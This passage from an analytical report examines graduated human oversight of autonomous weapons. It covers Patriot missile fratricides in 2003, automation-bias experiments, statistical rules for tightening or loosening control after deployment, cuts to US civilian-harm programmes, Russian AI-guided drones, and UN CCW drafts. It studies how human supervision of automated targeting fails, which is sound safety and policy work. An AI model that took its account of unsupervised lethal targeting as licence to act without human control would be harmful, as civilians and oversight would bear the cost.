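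At level 4, the weapon attacks if the operator does nothing, so it cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one who has looked away or one whose radio is jammed. Engineers can rule out the jammed radio by letting the weapon attack only while it receives a regular signal from the operator's station, but that signal does not show that anyone is paying attention.

When operators can no longer supervise a munition over a town, the safe default is for it to hold fire. On a warship under missile attack, holding fire could get the crew killed, so a navy may prefer its gun to keep firing if the control console fails. The navy should make that choice beforehand and treat the gun as unsupervised from the moment the console fails.

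### A time budget

Suppose checking a target takes 20 seconds and the software proposes one every 5 seconds. In ten minutes it proposes 120 targets, and one operator can check 30 of them. At level 3 the weapon does not attack the other 90, so the unit loses opportunities, while at level 4 it attacks all 90 unchecked. If 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, about two of those attacks will be wrongful engagements.

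The operator can keep up only by spending 5 seconds on each target. The log will then record 120 human decisions, so inspectors should examine how long each decision took as well as who made it.

Four operators would be just enough if targets appeared at perfectly regular intervals. Real targets come in bunches, and a queue forms. If targets reach an operator at random and each check takes *s* seconds, the average wait before a check begins is:

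wait = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of the operator's time spent checking targets. If each check takes 20 seconds, a target waits an average of 10 seconds when ρ is 50 per cent, 40 seconds when it is 80 per cent, and 100 seconds when it is 91 per cent. In 100 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than a kilometre.

The unit would need eight operators for each to be busy only half the time. If it has only one operator, it should limit the weapon to about one proposal every 40 seconds.

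A veto must also reach the munition before it can no longer break off its attack. Suppose that the munition signals its choice of target 15 seconds before that point. The video arrives 2 seconds late, the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, and the abort command takes 2 seconds to reach the munition. That leaves 8 seconds for a check that takes 20, so the operator has to decide before finishing it.

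### The Tornado shootdown

The Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode (level 3), it fires only if an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode (level 4), it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where its rules handled unusual cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army trust the system much more.

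At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on their screen showed it coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

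The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what the RAF inquiry found. Several failures had combined:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado matched it. The inquiry board said the description should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq.
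- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification system also had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew did not know about.
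- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command investigated and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

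How long a crew has to decide affects which remedy makes sense. ARI puts the time at less than ten seconds, citing Hawley, but *Patriot Wars* contains no such figure. A crew with one minute had some time to think, and mainly lacked information that contradicted the screen and the training to look for it.

### The F/A-18 shootdown

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which let commanders take a second look before any attack.

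The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown on 2 April. Two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier, when one battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile. It alerted a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

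Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

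The accounts conflict on whether the radar was tracking the jet and whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley explains more than Central Command, which did not say in its summary how operators confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley also led the Army's later efforts to improve operators' vigilance, though *Patriot Wars* is partly a personal recollection.

The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

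In either version, having more people look at the problem did not help. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. A second check needs a different source, such as the air force's record of where its own aircraft are.

A Patriot battery also mistakenly tracked a third friendly fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors. The task force still called the Patriot a "substantial success", Fox News reported, because the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic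 missiles.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory described this rate of 18 per cent as unacceptable. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively prevented Patriot from defending against them. Fortunately for the troops Patriot was protecting, no more missiles came.

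### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often people defer to a machine when it is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure that frequency with simple identification tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

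Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators more inclined to defer than no course. Some of the advice was correct, however, so switching was not always a mistake.

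Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
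| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. This interpretation is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds nearly equal the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who already agreed with the AI.

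The halved error rate is encouraging but does not prove that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and more of them had studied science or engineering. The comparison adjusts for practice scores but not for everything that leads someone to attend West Point. The surveys also took place three years apart, and a median of 12 minutes at a computer is very different from a night shift in a war.

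Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but the label gave no information about whether the advice was correct, which the researchers had randomised. This should worry anyone designing graduated oversight, because a real certificate of reliability may likewise lead operators to relax in conditions that the tests never covered.

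### The better the machine, the weaker the supervisor

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for any scheme that loosens control as reliability improves.

An operator who sees 50 proposals per shift will encounter an error about every two shifts if one proposal in 100 is wrong. If one in 10,000 is wrong, errors will be 200 shifts apart on average, and the operator may finish a tour of duty without encountering any.

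According to Hawley, long periods without trouble make operators complacent, so they stop making checks. They also lose skill through lack of practice and take longer to understand what is happening when something goes wrong. The general who requested the review of the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The decline can cancel out an improvement in the weapon, as these illustrative figures show:

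| Wrong proposals | Errors the operator catches | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000 |

If improved software makes a tenth as many mistakes, wrong attacks should also fall to a tenth, provided the operator still catches the same share of mistakes. If that share falls from 90 to 50 per cent, wrong attacks only halve, and if the operator stops checking altogether, they do not fall at all. Officials must therefore measure the operator's catch rate again after each substantial improvement, rather than rely on a figure from when the weapon made more mistakes.

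An inattentive supervisor may still prevent a second wrongful attack after noticing the first. But if tests show that the operator catches almost no wrongful attacks beforehand, it is more honest to grade the weapon as unsupervised and limit its use accordingly.

Distrusting the system can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Operators therefore need to know when to doubt the system, and telling them to doubt it more is not enough.

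### The 2026 debate

ARI argues that on-the-loop supervision "collapses" under realistic conditions. Autonomy is most useful when there are many targets, little time or no communications, but people supervise worst under those conditions. ARI's main historical example is the F/A-18 shootdown, in which a human step meant to restore control triggered the attack.

The diagnosis is largely right, but the Patriot cases give little support to ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds for a human decision. The crew in the Tornado case had about a minute. Patriot might also qualify for ARI's own exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The five-second figure rests partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them. According to ARI, people grasp very little in under 3 seconds and keep improving until about 7. Judging whether a distant radar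 track is a friendly aircraft is a different task and may take much longer.

ARI's other proposal fits the Patriot evidence better. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, the supplier would have to document the system's training data, known failures, and the settings where nobody should use it. A similar document for Patriot might have warned crews that the system's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a descending aircraft.

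"Collapses" also overstates the evidence. Wrongful attacks lead to inquiries, but attacks that an operator correctly stops often leave no public record, so nobody knows how often supervision works. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern about human approval, warning that it may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

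In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement, drawing on a personal mistake. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

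Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but a person must still make the decision in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the child's behaviour and the context to judge which. In Ramos's view, software only compares patterns, and more data will not enable it to make that judgment. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

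The story fits this argument poorly, because an experienced leader with good information chose the wrong target. It better supports the case for accountability, because Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no weapon could have done. Ramos's exception for structured airspace also calls for caution, since both Patriot shootdowns happened in airspace the coalition was supposed to be controlling.

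### Use limits, interfaces and training

Supporters of graduated oversight can reply that limits on the weapon's use, better interfaces and training can make up for weak live supervision. Hawley supports highly automated defence against large missile attacks because operators trying to control every shot would be overwhelmed.

The Tornado inquiry offers some evidence for setting limits in advance, since a target description fitted to Iraq's weapons might have excluded the aircraft before the crew had to make a decision. In the F/A-18 case, keeping launchers on standby was a reasonable limit, but it failed because it depended on the tactical director remembering that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode.

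An on-screen warning that readying the launchers would start an attack might have prevented that mistake. Designers often learn of such problems too late. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how the US military usually fixes a system's requirements first and consults operators near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

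A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Showing operators more information does not always help, and explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An operator might therefore have to classify the object before seeing the software's classification, though this takes time that a missile-defence crew may not have.

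After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like the shootdowns to its training courses and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it kept reassigning operators before they became expert. A decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

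Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases so they learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely. Simulators help, but they cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most.

The evidence that people supervise automation poorly is stronger than the evidence that these remedies work. A scheme should therefore give a crew credit for the errors it catches, not for completing a course. If a crew stops 45 of 50 false targets planted in an exercise, its true catch rate could be as low as about 80 per cent, and planners should use the lower figure. Some of the false targets should appear without warning late in a long, uneventful shift, because operators are most likely to have stopped checking by then.

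## Reviewing the record after deployment and changing the level

Reviewers can learn from a weapon's past attacks by comparing its record in service with the performance officials assumed when they set its level of human control. If it performs worse than assumed, that is a reason to tighten control. Far more evidence is needed to loosen control, though a good record may eventually justify doing so.

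### What the weapon must log

For each use, the weapon and its control station should record:

- the software version, the level of control and the use limits in the order;
- the time, the position, and whether satellite navigation and the radio link were working;
- the images or radar readings behind each choice of target, and the target description they matched;
- the objects the weapon examined and left alone;
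- what the operator saw and decided, and how long the decision took;
- any command to stop, and what the weapon did next.

Designers could easily forget to have the record include the objects the weapon left alone. A munition that attacks two buses after passing 50 civilian vehicles is far less reliable than one that attacks two after passing 50,000, but reviewers couldn't see the difference if the record only listed attacks.

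A single-use munition destroys its memory when it explodes. It can transmit its record before impact, but an enemy may detect the signal. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a commander might value radio silence more than the ability to monitor the weapon. That may be a sound choice in battle, but it leaves reviewers without evidence, so attacks with no record should not count towards loosening human control.

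### From the attack to a decision

The review itself has five steps:

1. Within hours, the unit that launched the weapon compares the log with any footage of the strike and reports anything doubtful.
2. A team outside the operation's chain of command examines every doubtful attack, every allegation from residents, hospitals or journalists, and a random sample of the attacks that the unit recorded as correct.
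3. The team classifies what went wrong and looks for the cause.
4. It warns every unit that uses the same software version, and informs the testers, the weapon reviewers and the manufacturer.
5. An official who does not command the operation decides whether to change the level of control. Commanders in the field may tighten it at once without waiting for that decision.

The random sample is meant to catch errors that a unit missed or concealed. If 10 of 400 attacks recorded as correct were wrongful engagements, a sample of 60 would have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one.

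UNIDIR distinguishes a failure, in which a weapon does not perform as intended, from an accident, in which a failure harms people unintentionally. Reviewers need finer classes than these:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrongful engagement | The munition dives at a bus, even if it misses |
| Near miss | The software selects a bus and the operator refuses |
| Breach of a limit | The munition leaves its area or flies on after an abort command |
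| Unexpected civilian harm | It hits the right vehicle but kills people nobody knew were there |
| Missed target | It ignores a valid target |

An error that the operator caught, or near miss, still counts against the weapon's reliability record. If operators are doing their job, near misses are more frequent than wrongful engagements, so a rise in near misses gives earlier warning than a rise in wrongful engagements.

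Finding the cause can take months. UNIDIR's list of possible causes includes coding errors, poor interfaces, weak training, jamming, and surroundings that changed after launch. Reviewers should not wait for an explanation before acting, since every weapon with the same software probably has the same flaw:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One wrongful engagement, within the approved rate | Investigate, and keep the level unless the harm was severe |
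| Several weapons make the same error within days | Suspend attacks without human approval for that software version |
| Errors occur only in a known condition, such as fog | Forbid use in fog until testers confirm a correction |
| More errors than the approved rate can explain | Return to the default level and test again |
| The correction changes how the weapon chooses targets | Hold a new weapon review |
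| A long clean record, confirmed by new tests | Consider loosening control by one level |

Operators will hide near misses if reporting one can end their careers. The scheme should protect people who promptly report honest mistakes, while leaving investigators free to pursue recklessness or concealment. Other programmes need the information too, and the Senate committee proposed an incident repository for that purpose. The public should at least receive totals, and families should be told what happened to their relatives.

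### Three errors in 400 engagements

Suppose officials approved a munition for level 4, at which a person can veto an attack, because they expected at most 1 wrongful engagement per 1,000. After 400 engagements, reviewers have confirmed 3 wrongful ones. The expected rate would produce an average of at most 0.4.

This could be bad luck, so the reviewers calculate how often a weapon that exactly met the standard would do this badly. The chance of exactly *k* wrongful engagements is

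P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* engagements out of 400. The chance of none is 67.0 per cent, of one 26.8 per cent, and of two 5.4 per cent. That leaves about 0.8 per cent for three or more.

The approval therefore no longer holds, and the munition should return to the default level. The 0.8 per cent is not the chance that the weapon still meets the standard. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.5 to 22 per 1,000.

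If reviewers repeated the calculation after every attack, a good weapon would probably fail it by chance sooner or later. They should fix a few review points in advance:

| Engagements so far | Wrongful engagements that trigger tightening | Chance of this at the approved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 0.5% |

Across all four review points, a weapon that met the standard would have at most about a 2 per cent chance of losing its approval by mistake. Reviewers also don't have to wait for a review point. If the third error comes at engagement 250, they can tighten control immediately, because the count at 400 will be at least three.

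The formula assumes that errors are independent. If three munitions from one launch all attacked the same column of ambulances, a statistician might treat that as one event, and the 0.8 per cent figure would no longer apply. But a shared flaw is a stronger reason to suspend the weapon than three unrelated mistakes. One attack that kills dozens of civilians should also lead to suspension, however few errors have been recorded.

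### Why loosening needs more evidence

Now suppose that the first 400 engagements produced no errors. A weapon that makes 1 error per 1,000 engagements has a 67 per cent chance of such a record, but a weapon with five times that error rate has a 13 per cent chance. The record therefore does little to confirm the approved rate, even though three errors were enough to discredit it. Confirming the rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 engagements without an error, by the formula for test trials.

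Few weapons attack that often. Patriot had 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war. For most weapons, then, combat can give reasons to tighten control, but the case for loosening it has to rest mainly on tests.

Loosening control wrongly is also usually worse than tightening it needlessly, because the weapon may kill people before anyone notices, whereas a unit under needlessly tight control misses some chances to attack until reviewers correct the decision. Tighter control of a ship's missile defence could itself lead to deaths, so reviewers should first narrow what the gun may fire at or where it may operate in automatic mode.

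A request to loosen control should meet all of these conditions:

- The record covers the same software version, target type and environment as the proposed use.
- An independent team has checked enough attacks to estimate how many errors the units miss.
- New tests measure what the weapon chooses without human correction.
- Control loosens by one level at a time, and the permission expires unless officials renew it.

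A military can collect some of this evidence without extra risk. When a human approves each attack, reviewers can check the weapon's proposals afterwards and count how many were wrong. They should not rely on the operator's decisions, because an operator who mistakenly approved an attack on a bus will not have reported that proposal as an error.

The scheme should let a weapon return to its previous level of control once engineers have found and corrected the cause of its poor performance and the new version has passed its tests. If the rules could only tighten control, a weapon might stay under tight control for years after one bad month, and almost any weapon will have a bad month in a long war. A state with a fixed minimum of human control can use the same rules above that minimum.

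### Why war records look too good

Reviewers can count only the errors they find. If they find a third of wrongful engagements, a record of 3 in 400 means that about 9 occurred. Missed errors have a worse effect on decisions to loosen oversight, because at that detection rate the weapon needs about 9,000 apparently clean engagements instead of 2,995. If reviewers find only a tenth of errors, it needs about 30,000.

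Detection rates can be lower than that. For a 2017 investigation in the New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. People chose those targets, so the finding doesn't measure how well autonomous weapons perform, but it shows how many deaths a military can miss when it assesses strikes mostly from the air. Bodies may lie under rubble, and survivors may have no safe way to report a death to the force that caused it.

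A death toll also depends on which deaths a military chooses to count. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure excluded all deaths from air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

Leaving attacks with missing logs out of the calculation also makes the weapon look safer than it is. Jamming can stop a munition from transmitting its record and can also throw it off course, so attacks without logs are more likely than average to have gone wrong.

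Units that investigate themselves have reasons to find nothing wrong. UNIDIR reproduces political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of two views about safety in dangerous organisations. Optimists think such organisations can learn from accidents by trial and error, while pessimists expect "denial of responsibility, faulty reporting, and reconstruction of history" to cripple that learning. The pessimists' view probably fits an army at war better than it fits most organisations, since admitting an error can help the enemy's propaganda as well as harm a career.

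Even an accurate record goes out of date when conditions change. Suppose a munition makes 2,000 attacks without an error, then the enemy starts disguising civilian trucks as armoured vehicles, and 3 of the next 100 attacks are wrong. A weapon that met a standard of one error per 1,000 attacks would still have about a 35 per cent chance of making at least 3 errors in 2,100 attacks, so the full record looks normal. Its chance of making at least 3 errors in the last 100 attacks is only about 0.015 per cent. Reviewers should therefore also check the most recent attacks separately, in blocks whose size they fixed beforehand. If they chose where a block begins after seeing the results, they could find an alarming run in almost any record.

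### The US civilian harm programme

The United States had begun to build, for all its weapons, much of what such a review needs. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan called for detailed mapping of where civilians were before an attack and investigation of reported deaths afterwards. The department placed specialists in its regional commands, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and began building a data platform for standard incident reports.

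Most of this work has since stopped. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other 4. That month, officials proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the programme. No formal decision followed, but staff left and the Army stopped funding the data platform, which was due for first use in October 2025. By the plan's deadline that autumn, the department had not fully met any objective.

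The inspector general also describes a problem that any review scheme could face. Components reported their own progress in a tracking tool, and an official in the responsible office said the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors could not access the tool to confirm this.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the civilian-protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Hegseth regarded it as "woke" and a distraction from lethality, and the Army's leadership called it redundant. The commanders he consulted disagreed. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It said it needed to keep at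 least 9 of its 16 specialists, but it was left with one.

Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre went from 40 staff to 9 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the US strike in February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help the remaining staff sort through many reports, but they would then also have to guard against automation bias in the review.

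Outdated intelligence was to blame, according to early accounts of the Minab investigation. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed. Nobody has publicly shown that they did, and the cuts make it harder to find out.

The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, but in late August this was still a proposal. In September a multinational group on civilian protection that the United States had helped to found met at NATO headquarters, and the United States sent no delegation (Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

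Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the centre. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says the inspector general found violations of the law. The summary of the inspector general's report is more cautious, saying that the department "may not comply" with the policy the law requires. Colby's office did not accept that it needed a plan to ensure compliance.

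The US military currently has little independent capacity to check whether a weapon's service record is accurate. Until that changes, it should not use such a record to loosen human control.

### What is known from Ukraine

Both Russia and Ukraine are trying out drones that choose targets, but neither appears to have published an error rate. Outsiders' knowledge of these drones comes from wreckage, officials and drone makers.

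In the best-documented case, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones was transmitting. Each carried a small Nvidia computer, which investigators believe made the targeting decisions. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its navigation images and the code showing which kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

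The investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone picks the object to hit, such as a propane tank.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was controlling the drones in flight. The evidence about what this particular drone selected is weaker, because the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and the analysis came from one side in the war. Reviewers would also have to examine the operator's order separately from the software's choice of target. The drone may have picked the wrong object, but a person had apparently sent it to a petrol station. If the station was not a military objective, the attack would have been unlawful even if the drone had worked perfectly, and the software's error rate would not show that.

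Outside registers of AI incidents can help reviewers find such cases, but they are a poor basis for statistics. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, was generated by AI from press reports. It states that the drone "independently selected" the petrol station, but in Meduza's account a person chose the station and the drone chose what to hit there.

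*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington research organisation CSIS, finds that Russia scales up new drones such as the Molniya, the type used in Zaporizhzhia, only after they have proved themselves in battle. It also describes the V2U, another Russian drone, which has been seen selecting targets independently and lacks the parts an operator would need to control it. But a drone may prove itself in battle just by reaching and destroying things. If nobody counts the civilians attacked, a design that attacks many of them could still be scaled up.

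The evidence from Ukraine is thin as well. The head of the drone maker Aero Center described a one-time test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which they attacked any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the quadcopters had killed them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose targets compared with human pilots. The account comes from a company that sells drones, and it does not establish how many quadcopters flew or what else they attacked. Ukraine's former defence minister has also described tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets, and Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those tests.

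An official deciding on a level of human control needs to know how many attacks a weapon has made, what share were wrong and the conditions in which they happened. A drone maker could truthfully advertise any of these weapons as "combat-proven" without providing that information.

### Review and responsibility after an attack

Live supervision can stop a wrongful attack before it happens, while a review can only help prevent later ones. Some of the evidence for tightening control also comes from attacks that have already harmed people. If a munition's true rate is 10 wrongful engagements per 1,000 attacks, ten times the approved rate, the third wrongful engagement comes after 300 attacks on average. Officials should therefore not accept looser supervision in exchange for a promise of better reviews.

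A review can still establish who was responsible, but it needs a complete log, because otherwise the commander, the manufacturer and the operator can each blame the software. With the log, investigators can determine whether the commander launched the munition outside its approved area, the manufacturer concealed a known fault, or the operator had only four seconds to check a target.

The people harmed also need an answer, and often money for treatment or a new home. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the retreat of the US programme has left victims without access to repair or amends. Before the first launch, a state that fields autonomous weapons should set up a way for civilians to report harm and claim payment. It should not make them wait for engineers to work out why the weapon failed.

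## Testing the scheme against international rules and objections of principle

A state can set up graduated oversight on its own, but other states then have to trust its grading, and people who object to autonomous weapons on principle have no reason to accept its thresholds. International rules could make the grading easier for other states to trust. The expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for such rules, and parts of its drafts resemble a graduated scheme.

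### The December 2025 draft

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its Chair revised between rounds of talks. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The phrase "context-appropriate" reflects the main premise of graduated oversight.

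Under the draft, states should ensure this control by:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning as it flies;
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
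- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Later parts of the draft cover most of the other stages of a graduated scheme. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews and repeat them when a modification significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets. They should test weapons, including through realistic simulations, and take steps against automation bias. They must also have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL.

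The draft doesn't connect these stages. It sets no scale or minimum level of control, and doesn't make the level depend on test results. A munition beyond radio contact could satisfy the whole list with a timer, a programmed boundary and a limit of one attack, so the draft would allow even level 5 on ICRAC's scale.

A November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but the December 2025 draft contains no such prohibition. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes that the Chair also moved the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That suited governments that say existing law does not require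 human control.

### What the September 2026 report kept

The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026 (in fact early on the 5th, after the Chair had proposed stopping the clock). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but considers its description of autonomous weapons only a mixed success.

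According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law, and still restricts systems that cannot comply. Much of the detail has gone. A South Korean weekly compared the Chair's June 2026 draft with the final text in Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Its findings and those of Human Rights Watch allow a comparison with the December draft:

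| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Prohibited | Clause removed |
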